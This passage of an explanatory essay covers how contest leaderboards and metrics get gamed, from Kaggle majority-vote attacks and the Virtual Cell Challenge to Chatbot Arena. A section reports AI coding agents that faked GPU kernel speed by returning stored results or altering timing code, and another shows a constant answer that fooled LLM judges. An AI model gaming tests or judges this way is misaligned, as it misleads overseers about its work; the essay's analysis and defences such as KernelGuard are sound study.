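Rounding is a weaker defence here than against the log-loss attack. The majority vote still works even if the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, about 0.016 for 4,000 cases, and Kaggle gave scores to five decimal places. An entrant could also do something similar accidentally by averaging the versions of a model that happened to score best.

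Some entrants tune to the leaderboard on purpose. In a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson that drew nearly 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) records that the team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings, a peak absent from its private score.

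### Reporting only large improvements

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals much less. It shows a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's best published error rate is 0.23. If the team's next entry has an error rate of 0.226, the leaderboard still shows 0.23. If the following entry has an error rate of 0.214, the leaderboard shows 0.21, which is the new rate rounded to a multiple of the margin.

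An error rate can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times on its way from 1 to 0. All the other submissions, however many there are, tell the team only that it has not improved enough. Random lists soon stop beating the best score so far, and the entrant then has nothing new to vote with. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 public cases and 400 submissions, this expression is about 0.15, which is too loose to reassure the organizers of a close contest. Its slow growth matters more than its size. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so many more submissions add little to the possible error. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

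The margin can be difficult to choose in advance, so another version sets its own. It compares the new entry with the previous best on each test case and requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference. In a simulation of the majority-vote attack, this version kept the inflation small. When it was applied to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences in score were not statistically significant. Honest entrants would therefore have lost little in the final standings, although they would not have seen their smaller improvements along the way.

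The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but that the number of test cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Contests usually forbid multiple accounts, but people use them anyway. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on identifying structures in medical scans. The organisers found accounts with identical scores across many classes and test cases, which is implausible for models trained by different teams. The account holders did not reply to requests for clarification, and the organisers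 removed the duplicates.

### How much overfitting real contests show

Ordinary contests show little sign of overfitting to public scores, even though these attacks make those scores look fragile. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests. If entrants had been fitting the public answers, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

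Substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard was rare. The clearest evidence comes from 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the largest of which had over 35,000 submissions. Private scores almost always rose along with public ones. Among the top 10% of submissions, some contests had public scores that were too high, but typically by less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps between public and private scores as large as those observed. In most of the biggest contests, large gaps were more common than chance alone would explain, especially among the best entries. So there was probably some overfitting, but too little to make the scores misleading.

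Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps than the rest, and all five had unusual test sets. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split between public and private cases was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 cases, and two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. They also suspect that differences between the test data and new data may now be a more pressing problem than repeated use of the same test set. Bönisch and Losaria take the Kaggle contests with the largest gaps as a sign that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, but such gaps can also come from small test sets or uneven splits.

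The size of the test set explains much of the difference between the attacks and this record. By the same approximation, an attack using 400 random submissions and a majority vote would score nearly 90% on 90 public cases and about 57% on 4,000. It would score about 51% on 250,000 cases, roughly the number in the public set of the largest accuracy contest. A team in that contest could gain far more by improving its model than by using this attack.

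Most entrants also don't behave like attackers. They train on the training data and use the leaderboard mainly to check whether a new version is better. Blum and Hardt point out that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Roelofs and colleagues measured what thousands of these ordinary entrants did, but organisers who offer a large prize on a small test set should plan for the worst that a determined entrant could do, which Blum and Hardt's theory describes.

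An effect that barely changes the scores can still change who wins, because leading entries are often very close. Whitehill notes that the top two teams in the 2015 KDD Cup differed by 0.0003 in AUC. When many teams have nearly equal scores, rankings can also change a lot without any overfitting. A private test set protects the final ranking from tuning on the public set, provided entrants have not also been getting scores on the private set.

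### Ten thousand scores on one hundred tasks

The ARC Prize contests did not have this protection at first. They use ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The 2024 contest offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of 100 private puzzles, and nobody claimed it.

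Those 100 tasks had not changed since 2019. Four contests had used them to calculate scores during the competition, and the 2024 contest used them for the final ranking too. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) estimates that entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on them. The 2024 contest alone had 17,789 entries, so the real number may be higher. Each score might reveal very little about the hidden tasks, but the paper describes the total as a significant risk.

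Kaggle ran the entries on a machine with no internet connection, so entrants never saw the private tasks and could not probe them one by one as Whitehill did. They could still learn which changes raised their score. For example, a team could have submitted a program that attempted only the tasks with large grids and found out how many of those it solved. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) warn in *ARC-AGI-2* that, over thousands of submissions, systems could become tuned to the peculiarities of these 100 tasks instead of getting better at reasoning.

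The organisers do not show that leaderboard feedback led to overfitting, and their figures suggest that any effect on the winners was modest. In mid-2024 they added another 100 hidden tasks, called semi-private because commercial AI services had processed them. The 2024 winners scored 53.5% on the old private tasks and 56% on the semi-private ones. The 2020 winner, who could not have tuned to tasks added four years later, scored 20% and 17%. With only 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so both differences could be due to chance. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, which could hide some overfitting.

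For 2025 the organisers introduced a new collection, ARC-AGI-2, partly to replace tasks that brute-force program search could solve. They now use 120 semi-private tasks for scores during the contest and a separate 120 private tasks for the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, but leaderboard scores no longer came from the tasks that decided the prizes.

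To make the sets easier to compare, the organisers also tested the tasks on 407 people and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. If a system does much worse on one set than another, it is therefore unlikely to be because that set is harder for people. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a system that scored 76.11% on the public tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and interprets the gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But the gap is only about four tasks out of 120, which could easily be due to chance.

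The new sets are still small. A rule of thumb is that a test set needs 100/E cases, where E is the winner's error rate. The 2025 winner failed on 76% of the 120 tasks, so that number was nearly enough. For a winner who solved 85%, the rule would require about 670.

Separating the sets also doesn't stop the private tasks from resembling the public ones. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a task, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colours. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC from its training data. If the public and private tasks are similar enough, such a model can do well on private tasks it has never seen without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues believe this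 is happening, but could not tell how much it raises scores or whether any developer intended it.

The next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), switched to interactive environments that the system has to explore. Its official leaderboard focuses on general-purpose models that have not been specially prepared for the test. The organisers had found that existing models could solve some environments when given the right handcrafted strategy, and they did not want the leaderboard to measure the strategy writer's ingenuity. This focus makes the contest less open, and it still depends on the organisers being able to tell whether a developer has prepared a model for the test.

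## Gaps in the scoring formula

A scoring formula has a gap if entrants can raise their score by doing something the organisers did not want, without information about the answers. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by claudiachu99, recounts how a group of classmates tried exploiting both a leak and a gap in a 2025 contest on predicting how cells respond when a gene is silenced. The organisers had told entrants how many cells they had measured for each silenced gene and how much RNA a typical cell contained. Silencing an important gene harms cells, so these numbers were a clue to the size of the effect. That is leakage, because the numbers come from the experiment that the prediction should replace. The group's other idea was to submit untreated cells in which almost every gene looked inactive, so that any prediction looked like a large change. This worked without any information about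 the answers because the formula compared two sets of cells and entrants supplied both.

### Three metrics and a floor at zero

The contest was the first Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, so counting the copies shows how active the gene is. Arc had silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells, and counted the RNA in about 300,000 individual cells. Entrants received the results for 150 of the silenced genes. Arc used the results for another 50 to score the public leaderboard and the results for the last 100 to decide the prizes. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the question was whether a computational model could replace the experiment.

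Arc scored the predictions with three metrics. Mean absolute error is the average difference between predicted and measured activity across about 18,000 genes. The perturbation discrimination score tests whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene is closer to its true effect than to the true effects of silencing the other genes. It is 1 if the right effect is always the closest and about 0.5 for guessing. The differential expression score is roughly the share of real changes in gene activity that the entry identified.

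To combine the metrics, Arc compared each result with a simple baseline that predicts the same effect for every silenced gene, namely the average effect in the training data. nathanlapierre731428, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, explains that an entry scored 0 on a metric if it did no better than the baseline and 1 if it was perfect. If m is the entry's result, b the baseline's and p a perfect result, this gives

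s = max(0, (m − b) / (p − b))

The final score was the average of the three values of s. Suppose the baseline scores 0.5 on discrimination and 0.1 on differential expression, and an entry scores 0.75 and 0.28. Its scaled scores are 0.5 and 0.2. If its mean absolute error is twice the baseline's, the fraction is −1, but the floor raises it to 0. The final score is then 0.23 instead of −0.1, and it would still be 0.23 if the error were a hundred times the baseline's.

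Almost every entry had a larger error than the baseline. Most genes respond weakly or inconsistently and the measurements are noisy, so a cautious guess near the average is hard to beat. The problem extends beyond this contest. As late as December 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, found that their model was the only one of its broad kind to beat an average-response baseline, though on a different metric. Once a team had given up on the error metric, it could make its predictions less accurate without further penalty. gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, pointed out during the contest that this metric should have counterbalanced the other two.

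### Why larger predictions scored better

Suppose that silencing gene A raises the activity of one other gene by 2 units and lowers that of another by 2, while silencing gene B raises both by only 0.1. An entrant predicts the effect of silencing A in the right direction but too timidly, as +0.5 and −0.5. The contest measured distance by adding up the absolute differences over all genes, so the timid prediction is closer to B's effect than to A's. Multiplying it by 20 puts A first:

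| Prediction for A | Distance from A's true effect (+2, −2) | Distance from B's true effect (+0.1, +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| +10, −10 | 16 | 20 |

The average error per gene has meanwhile risen from 1.5 to 8. To see why this works in general, let p_j be the predicted change in gene j, t_j a true change, and c the number by which the entrant multiplies every prediction. Once c is large enough, the distance is

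Σ |c·p_j − t_j| = c Σ |p_j| − Σ sign(p_j)·t_j

The first term on the right is the same for every true effect, so only the second can affect the ranking. The second term sums the true changes, counting those in the predicted direction as positive and those in the opposite direction as negative. In the example, it is 4 for A and 0 for B. Enlarging the predictions therefore turns a test of size and direction into a test of direction alone. Raising the variance of the predictions can do much the same, since it exaggerates the differences between them.

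During the contest, in which they came third, Liu, Zhang and colleagues worked out this mathematics in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). To test it, they took the measured effects of silencing 115 genes in another type of cell and used them as predictions for the stem cells. These predictions scored barely above 0.5 with the contest's distance and nearly 0.8 with a measure that depends only on direction. When the team multiplied the predictions by increasingly large numbers, the contest's score rose steeply and then levelled off.

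Liu and colleagues argue that this is an inherent property of such distances, not "hacking". They have a point, because the predictions did contain information about which gene Arc had silenced, and the original distance had hidden it. But a biologist who took the enlarged predictions literally would be badly wrong about how much each gene changes. Liu and colleagues themselves write that enlarging predictions can artificially inflate the score. They suggest either comparing only directions or rescaling every prediction to the total size of the true effect before measuring distances. The second option is stricter, and in their own test it left the score close to 0.5.

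### Scoring without any information

Multiplying random predictions by 20 doesn't improve their discrimination score, because their directions are still random. The differential expression score had a worse gap. Entrants submitted predicted cells and their own untreated control cells, and the scoring program ran a statistical test to find which genes differed between the two. If the test found more genes than had really changed, the program kept only those with the largest proportional changes, up to the true number.

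Some teams submitted the control cells as raw counts and the predicted cells as logarithms of counts. A gene with 1,000 RNA copies has a logarithm of about 6.9 (after the usual addition of 1 to the count), so its activity seems to have fallen 145-fold. A gene with 3 copies has a logarithm of 1.4, so its activity seems to have fallen only about twofold. Every gene seems to have changed, and the most active genes the most. The most active genes also change most often in real experiments. In the training data, some of them changed in about 100 of the 150 cases. So the program's shortlist contained many of the right genes, whichever gene Arc had silenced. This helps explain why, as gmdbioinformatics reported, transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models.

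Arc updated the scoring program to reject entries that mixed the two formats. claudiachu99 then found that control cells with activity close to zero had the same effect and passed the new check. The predicted cells could be copies of the average untreated cell, the same for every silenced gene. This scored 0.32 for differential expression on the training data. nathanlapierre731428 had scored only about 0.39 by using half of the real cells for each silenced gene to predict the other half. The score was this low because the statistical test was so sensitive that one or two stray RNA copies could make an inactive gene count as changed, and even a repeat of the experiment could not reproduce that noise. An entry with no information about the silenced gene therefore got most of the way to the practical ceiling. However, claudiachu99 thought of the trick too late to try it on the leaderboard, and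 it did not improve the discrimination score.

### Winners, critics and a second prize

The winning team, from the company BioMap Research, combined a large pretrained neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. It trained the system directly on the contest's metrics and gave mean absolute error only a small weight. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines. Xi Peng of Sichuan University noticed that discrimination counted for about twice as much as differential expression in practice, and came second with a fairly plain neural network trained on averages over many cells. Liu and colleagues used statistical methods to combine published results from other cell types, then multiplied the predictions by a factor chosen to raise the discrimination score.

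nathanlapierre731428 considers the contest primarily an attempt to foster deep learning for single cells. On that reading, the third place at least was an unintended win. Simple methods did well further down too. nathanlapierre731428 spent most of the contest on deep learning, tried a form of regression in the last few weeks, and found that it immediately beat everything else. It came 38th. But Arc Institute had asked for a model that could replace an experiment, whatever the method, and the winner fell well short of that. Its mean absolute error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and this was the lowest error in the top ten.

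Without the floor, an error 37 times the baseline's would have scored −36 on that metric, and even perfect results on the other two would have left a final score of about −11. nathanlapierre731428 calculates that all of the top 50 would have had negative scores, and calls the floor the biggest mistake in the design. But removing it would have created a different problem, because an entrant who submitted the baseline itself would have scored 0 and beaten all 50. Teams would presumably have made more cautious predictions under that rule, but with no limit on the penalty, the contest might have been decided by mean absolute error alone.

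Arc noticed during the contest that the error metric no longer affected the leaderboard. It thought changing the formula midway would be unfair, so it added a $100,000 Generalist Prize. Arc took the 50 final entries with the highest scores under the original formula, ranked them on the original three metrics and four more, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won with a deep generative model trained on about seven million cells. A team that hadn't exploited the gaps could still have missed the prize because its original score was too low to be eligible.

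In its conclusions, Arc did not consider the effect of enlarging predictions a bug as such. It argued that teams had still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression, but the trick with the control cells casts doubt on this. Arc also acknowledged that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all the metrics, and that no single metric captures a model's quality.

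Some entrants thought the critics went too far. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) calls the metrics "not nearly as flawed as portrayed". Turbine, a company that simulates cells, came 15th with a type of regression that dates from 1970. It argues that no general formula can suit all biologists, because they want different things from a prediction, such as which genes change or by how much, but that Arc's was a reasonable first attempt. Its results give this some support, since the same regression was also among the best entries on the seven generalist metrics. But Turbine agrees that the metrics need to be more robust, and it found that one of the four added for the Generalist Prize scored predictions of averages too highly. The team that came 14th also complained of a lack of robust and biologically meaningful metrics, pablormier reports in *14th place in the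 Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

### The 2026 challenge

Arc changed the task and the scoring for the second contest. Entrants had to predict the effects of silencing genes in cell types for which they had seen only untreated examples. Arc measured six cell types, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. It supplied no training set, but teams could use any other data. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that a narrow scoring function encourages entrants to optimise for the metric instead of the biology, so the final ranking combined six metrics.

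Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November 2026 with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348. Illumina (2026) attributes its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of experiments on silenced genes. FlowState had no laboratory and no pretrained model, and spent much of its effort making 222 public datasets comparable. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top five teams all started from the measured effects of silencing the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them to the new ones. Public data from one much-studied cell line covered 277 of the 300 genes. The rules allowed this, and a biologist with a new type of cell could do the same, so it wasn't leakage. However, an adviser to Arc said at the award event that the models did not yet add much beyond looking up a measurement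 from another cell line.

The broader formula still produced some odd results. Arc found that two entries with identical average predictions could differ in score by 0.004 because they generated the individual cells differently, while third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart. Silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 on the leaderboard data. This overprediction may have been ordinary error rather than a tactic, but the model still won by a wide margin.

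### Ending good games early

Because the 2025 formula had a floor, a terrible result lowered the score no more than a slightly bad one. Ranking by the median creates the opposite gap, since an excellent result raises the median no more than a slightly good one. In a 2021 contest, AI agents played NetHack, a notoriously difficult game in which the player must fetch an amulet from deep in a dungeon and escape with it. The contest ranked agents first by the number of games they won and then by their median score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No agent came close to winning a game, so the median score determined the ranking.

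If an agent scores 300, 600, 1,000, 4,000 and 30,000 in five games, its median is 1,000. Quitting the last two games at 1,500 points would leave the median unchanged and save time, which mattered because the organisers allowed only two hours for 512 games in the first phase. Some entries did stop once they reached a certain score. The clearest signs were in the best entry with a neural network, which quit 46% of its games, and the second-best entry without one, which quit 44%.

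The agents also had to play every type of character in turn, and a team could raise its median most easily by improving its results with weak characters such as the Tourist. Some entries kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters, but this took them no closer to the amulet. Staying there probably also contributed to the many deaths from fainting with hunger, because characters that don't explore run out of food.

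Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had pursued points at the expense of progress, and suggested rewarding milestones in the game instead. Ranking by the mean would have had its own drawback, because a few characters scored so much more than the rest that a handful of lucky games could have decided the order.

### Exploits by AI-written entries

AI agents that write contest entries now find gaps as well. Some contests ask for kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), and rank them by speed. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, by msuiche, describes an entry made with an AI agent that briefly led such a contest, run by the programming community GPU MODE. The task was a standard but laborious matrix calculation. The entry's official time was 1.203 milliseconds because it returned stored results and did no calculation during the timed run. After that entry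 was removed, the accepted version took about 40 milliseconds and ranked 27th.

Such exploits are fairly common. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU code rather than a contest, automatic checks rejected 14.5% of the AI agents' submissions. The most common trick was to compute at a lower precision than the task required, then convert the result back. Other submissions altered the timing functions.

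In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a defence they added to three live contests with both human entrants and coding agents. It applies fixed rules, checks whether a reported speed is physically possible, and uses a language model to look for new exploits, which are then added to the rules. Hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. Those figures count only detected exploits, so the true fall may have been smaller.

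## Winning over human and model judges

Organisers who can't write a good scoring formula can ask people to judge the entries. Shah and colleagues considered this unavoidable for the BASALT tasks, such as making a waterfall in Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it, because any automatic measure would probably need a definition of success, which the tasks lack. Judges can also notice failures that nobody would have thought to put in a formula. But they have limited time, see only part of what an entry does, and like some things that have little to do with the task, so an entry can gain votes without doing the task any better.

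### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether a person conversing with it in writing could tell it from a human. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, started a yearly contest based on this test, first held in Boston in November 1991. Ten members of the public with no special expertise in computing each typed messages to eight hidden partners, six programs and two people, for about seven minutes per partner. Each judge ranked the partners from least to most human and drew a line where the humans seemed to begin. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

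The organisers knew that no program could pass Turing's full test, so they gave each conversation partner a single topic and told the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as the topic for his program, which mostly repeated the judges' words or replied with something irrelevant. Five of the ten judges took it for a human, and it won.

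Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. If a program that is supposed to discuss burgundy wines replies with nonsense, the judge knows something is wrong. Nonsense from Weintraub's program counted as whimsy, and if a reply happened to fit, the judge could take it for wit. Shieber, who had been a referee, asked Weintraub afterwards how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rule against trickery prohibited both. Shieber thought Weintraub had exploited a loophole elegantly and deserved to win.

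The voting form may have helped too. The organisers had told the judges that at least two partners were human, and technical problems then reduced the number of humans from four to two. A judge who mistook a human for a program therefore had to label a program as human to follow the instructions. The contest's director replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases. At least one judge did mistake a human for a program, deciding that no human could know as much about Shakespeare as that partner did.

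Hutchens, an entrant himself, writes in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1996) that Weintraub's program won four of the first five contests. Thomas Whalen won the other, and then made his program play a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, which gave it an excuse for knowing nothing about books or evening television. Whalen blamed his defeats on his refusal to use non sequiturs. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes two later winners. The 1997 program had strong opinions about the previous night's political news, and the 1998 program claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. These characters helped excuse odd replies or steered the judges towards subjects the programmer had prepared, which is much easier than getting a program to understand what people say.

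Shieber's main objection was that the contest rewarded the wrong work. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, whose first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight. Meanwhile, scientists elsewhere have been learning things that will eventually make flight possible but would not yet help anyone win the prize.

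Loebner replied in *why a loebner prize* that he had insisted on an annual contest for this reason. He argued that a yearly prize would give entrants time for long-term work, and that primitive early winners would encourage others to enter. He added that better springs would have been useful too, because they would have made coach travel more comfortable. But a guaranteed prize doesn't solve Shieber's problem, because a team that spends ten years on the wing loses ten contests to teams with springs and may find it hard to justify entering. Hutchens judged in 1996 that the entrants' programs were no more capable than those of thirty years earlier. Five contests are a short trial, though, and Loebner also wanted to develop the Turing test itself and bring it to the public, which the contest did.

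### Votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar method on a much larger scale. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. But visitors may not check whether an answer is correct, and a long, neatly formatted or friendly answer can look better than it is.

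In April 2025, Meta's model Maverick rose to second place in the ranking, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* offers a possible explanation: the ranked version differed slightly from the public one and was "optimized for conversationality".

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, mention several attempts to correct rankings for length and style. A common approach adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

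P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b·d)))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and b is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes together. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. Without the correction, A's score would be about 0.4 higher than B's. If A's answers are longer by enough that b·d is typically 0.4, length explains the whole advantage and the two models get equal scores. Similar terms can correct for headings, lists and bold type.

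The length correction treats length as worthless in itself, although some answers are longer because they include a step the reader needed. It also does not adjust for appealing qualities that nobody has measured, such as flattery. Once a ranking favours short answers, entrants can exploit that instead.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also gain points by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that some companies did this on a large scale. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. Many of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on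 the same ranking.

A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a company tests N equally good versions, whose true score is μ, and their measured scores are s_1 to s_N. If N is at least 2, then

E[max(s_1, …, s_N)] > μ

so the highest score is too high on average, even though each score is fair on its own. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one model without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high.

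Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also notes that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between scores benefits from chance differences.

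LMArena's better argument is that the error from choosing a lucky version shrinks over time, because votes cast after the choice are not biased in that version's favour. If a model's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 should reduce the error to about 10 points, and 18,000 should reduce it to about 2. But LMArena had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, when most of the error could still remain. It said that in future, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

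New votes don't remove a real difference between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two final candidates for another model. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be luck too. LMArena thinks it is good for companies to use the ranking to find their best model. This is reasonable if the version that wins the votes is also the most useful one, which Maverick's users doubted. The software developer Simon Willison objected that withholding the other scores encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how well they are really doing. Singh and colleagues want the operators to publish every score and limit private tests, perhaps to three versions at a time. LMArena denies favouring anyone and says that all companies may test as many versions as it has capacity for.

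A company that tests often also learns what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. It does suggest that a model can improve on the kind of question Arena visitors ask without becoming much better in general.

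By 2026, the leading models had many more votes, but their scores were very close. At the start of September, the top two scored 1507 ± 5 (27,189 votes) and 1505 ± 4 (72,099 votes), according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology news site. Arena still marked one new Google model's score as preliminary. In the ranking for 16–22 November, IT之家 reported that first place led by 7 points and that only 2 points separated seventh from tenth. A 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of head-to-head votes. LMArena itself estimated that 50 private tests would add 11 points, which would have lifted the seventh-placed model to third, although the gain should be smaller with tens of thousands of votes. IT之家 advises readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

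### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so many benchmarks have a language model judge the answers. Zheng and colleagues tested three of these benchmarks with a "null model", a program that gives the same answer to every question. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Simple boasts about the quality of the answer won less than 1% of comparisons, but a text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing did better than any real model with a verified score:

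| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues developed the constant answer without using the benchmarks' questions, so its wins were not due to leakage. The correction for length made the result worse, raising the answer's win rate on AlpacaEval by almost ten points from 76.9% because the answer was short.

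In ordinary use, these benchmarks had ranked models in much the same order as Chatbot Arena. Those models were answering the questions, so the agreement did not show how the judge would score an entry designed to fool it. Newer judges may well resist this particular text. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed the problem immediately, so organisers who use a model judge can protect themselves with little effort by reading a sample from each leading entry.

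Kaggle ran a contest in 2025 on making model judges disagree. When judges disagree about an entry, its score depends on which judge the organisers chose. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence of an entry's quality than it seems, because models with similar training may share a weakness.

### Does bias matter if everyone knows the judges?

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that BASALT's judges might overlook things the organisers cared about, or give too much weight to things that hardly mattered. They did not consider this a major problem for the contest, because entrants should be trying to win the judges' approval, not the organisers'. They added that in real applications it would be important for the judgments to match real value.

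The idea behind this is good, because the contest was meant to test whether a technique can teach an agent what people want. Any group's wishes serve that purpose equally well. If the judges have an unusual preference for waterfalls at sunset, and an agent learns it from their comparisons, the technique has worked.

However, entrants need to find out what the judges like. Paid judging cost about $100 per submission, so Shah and colleagues planned to use it only at the end. Until then, anyone could vote on a practice leaderboard, and entrants had to compare other teams' agents each time they submitted a new version. Entrants would therefore have learned the tastes of their rivals and some volunteers, who might not agree with the paid judges. The rivals also had an interest in the practice ranking, since the organisers might use it to choose which entries reached the final judging.

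The argument also assumes that a bias is equally easy to learn from every kind of feedback. Suppose the players who recorded the demonstrations built small, sturdy animal pens, but the judges prefer large ones. A reward model trained on comparisons by people like the judges can learn this preference. Behavioural cloning will produce small pens, however well it learns from the demonstrations. The ranking would then favour the reward model because the judges' preferences differ from what the players built, and the organisers might conclude that it was the better technique.

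Even when entrants know what the judges like, they don't have to teach it to an agent. A team that notices that judges prefer smooth camera movements can write a rule that moves the camera smoothly. If the rule wins the votes, the team has won without the intended technique, as happened with the hand-written kitchen program.

Finally, a judge's verdict may be a mistake instead of a preference. The organisers' own example agent, trained by behavioural cloning, tended to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. A judge who didn't notice that the waterfall was already there might vote for this agent, and would change the vote after watching more carefully. Entrants who aim at verdicts like these train agents to look successful. Shah and colleagues wanted the contest to help people build systems that do what their designers intend, so this defeats its purpose. Harmless tastes that the practice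 voters and final judges share are much less of a problem.

### Making judges harder to win over

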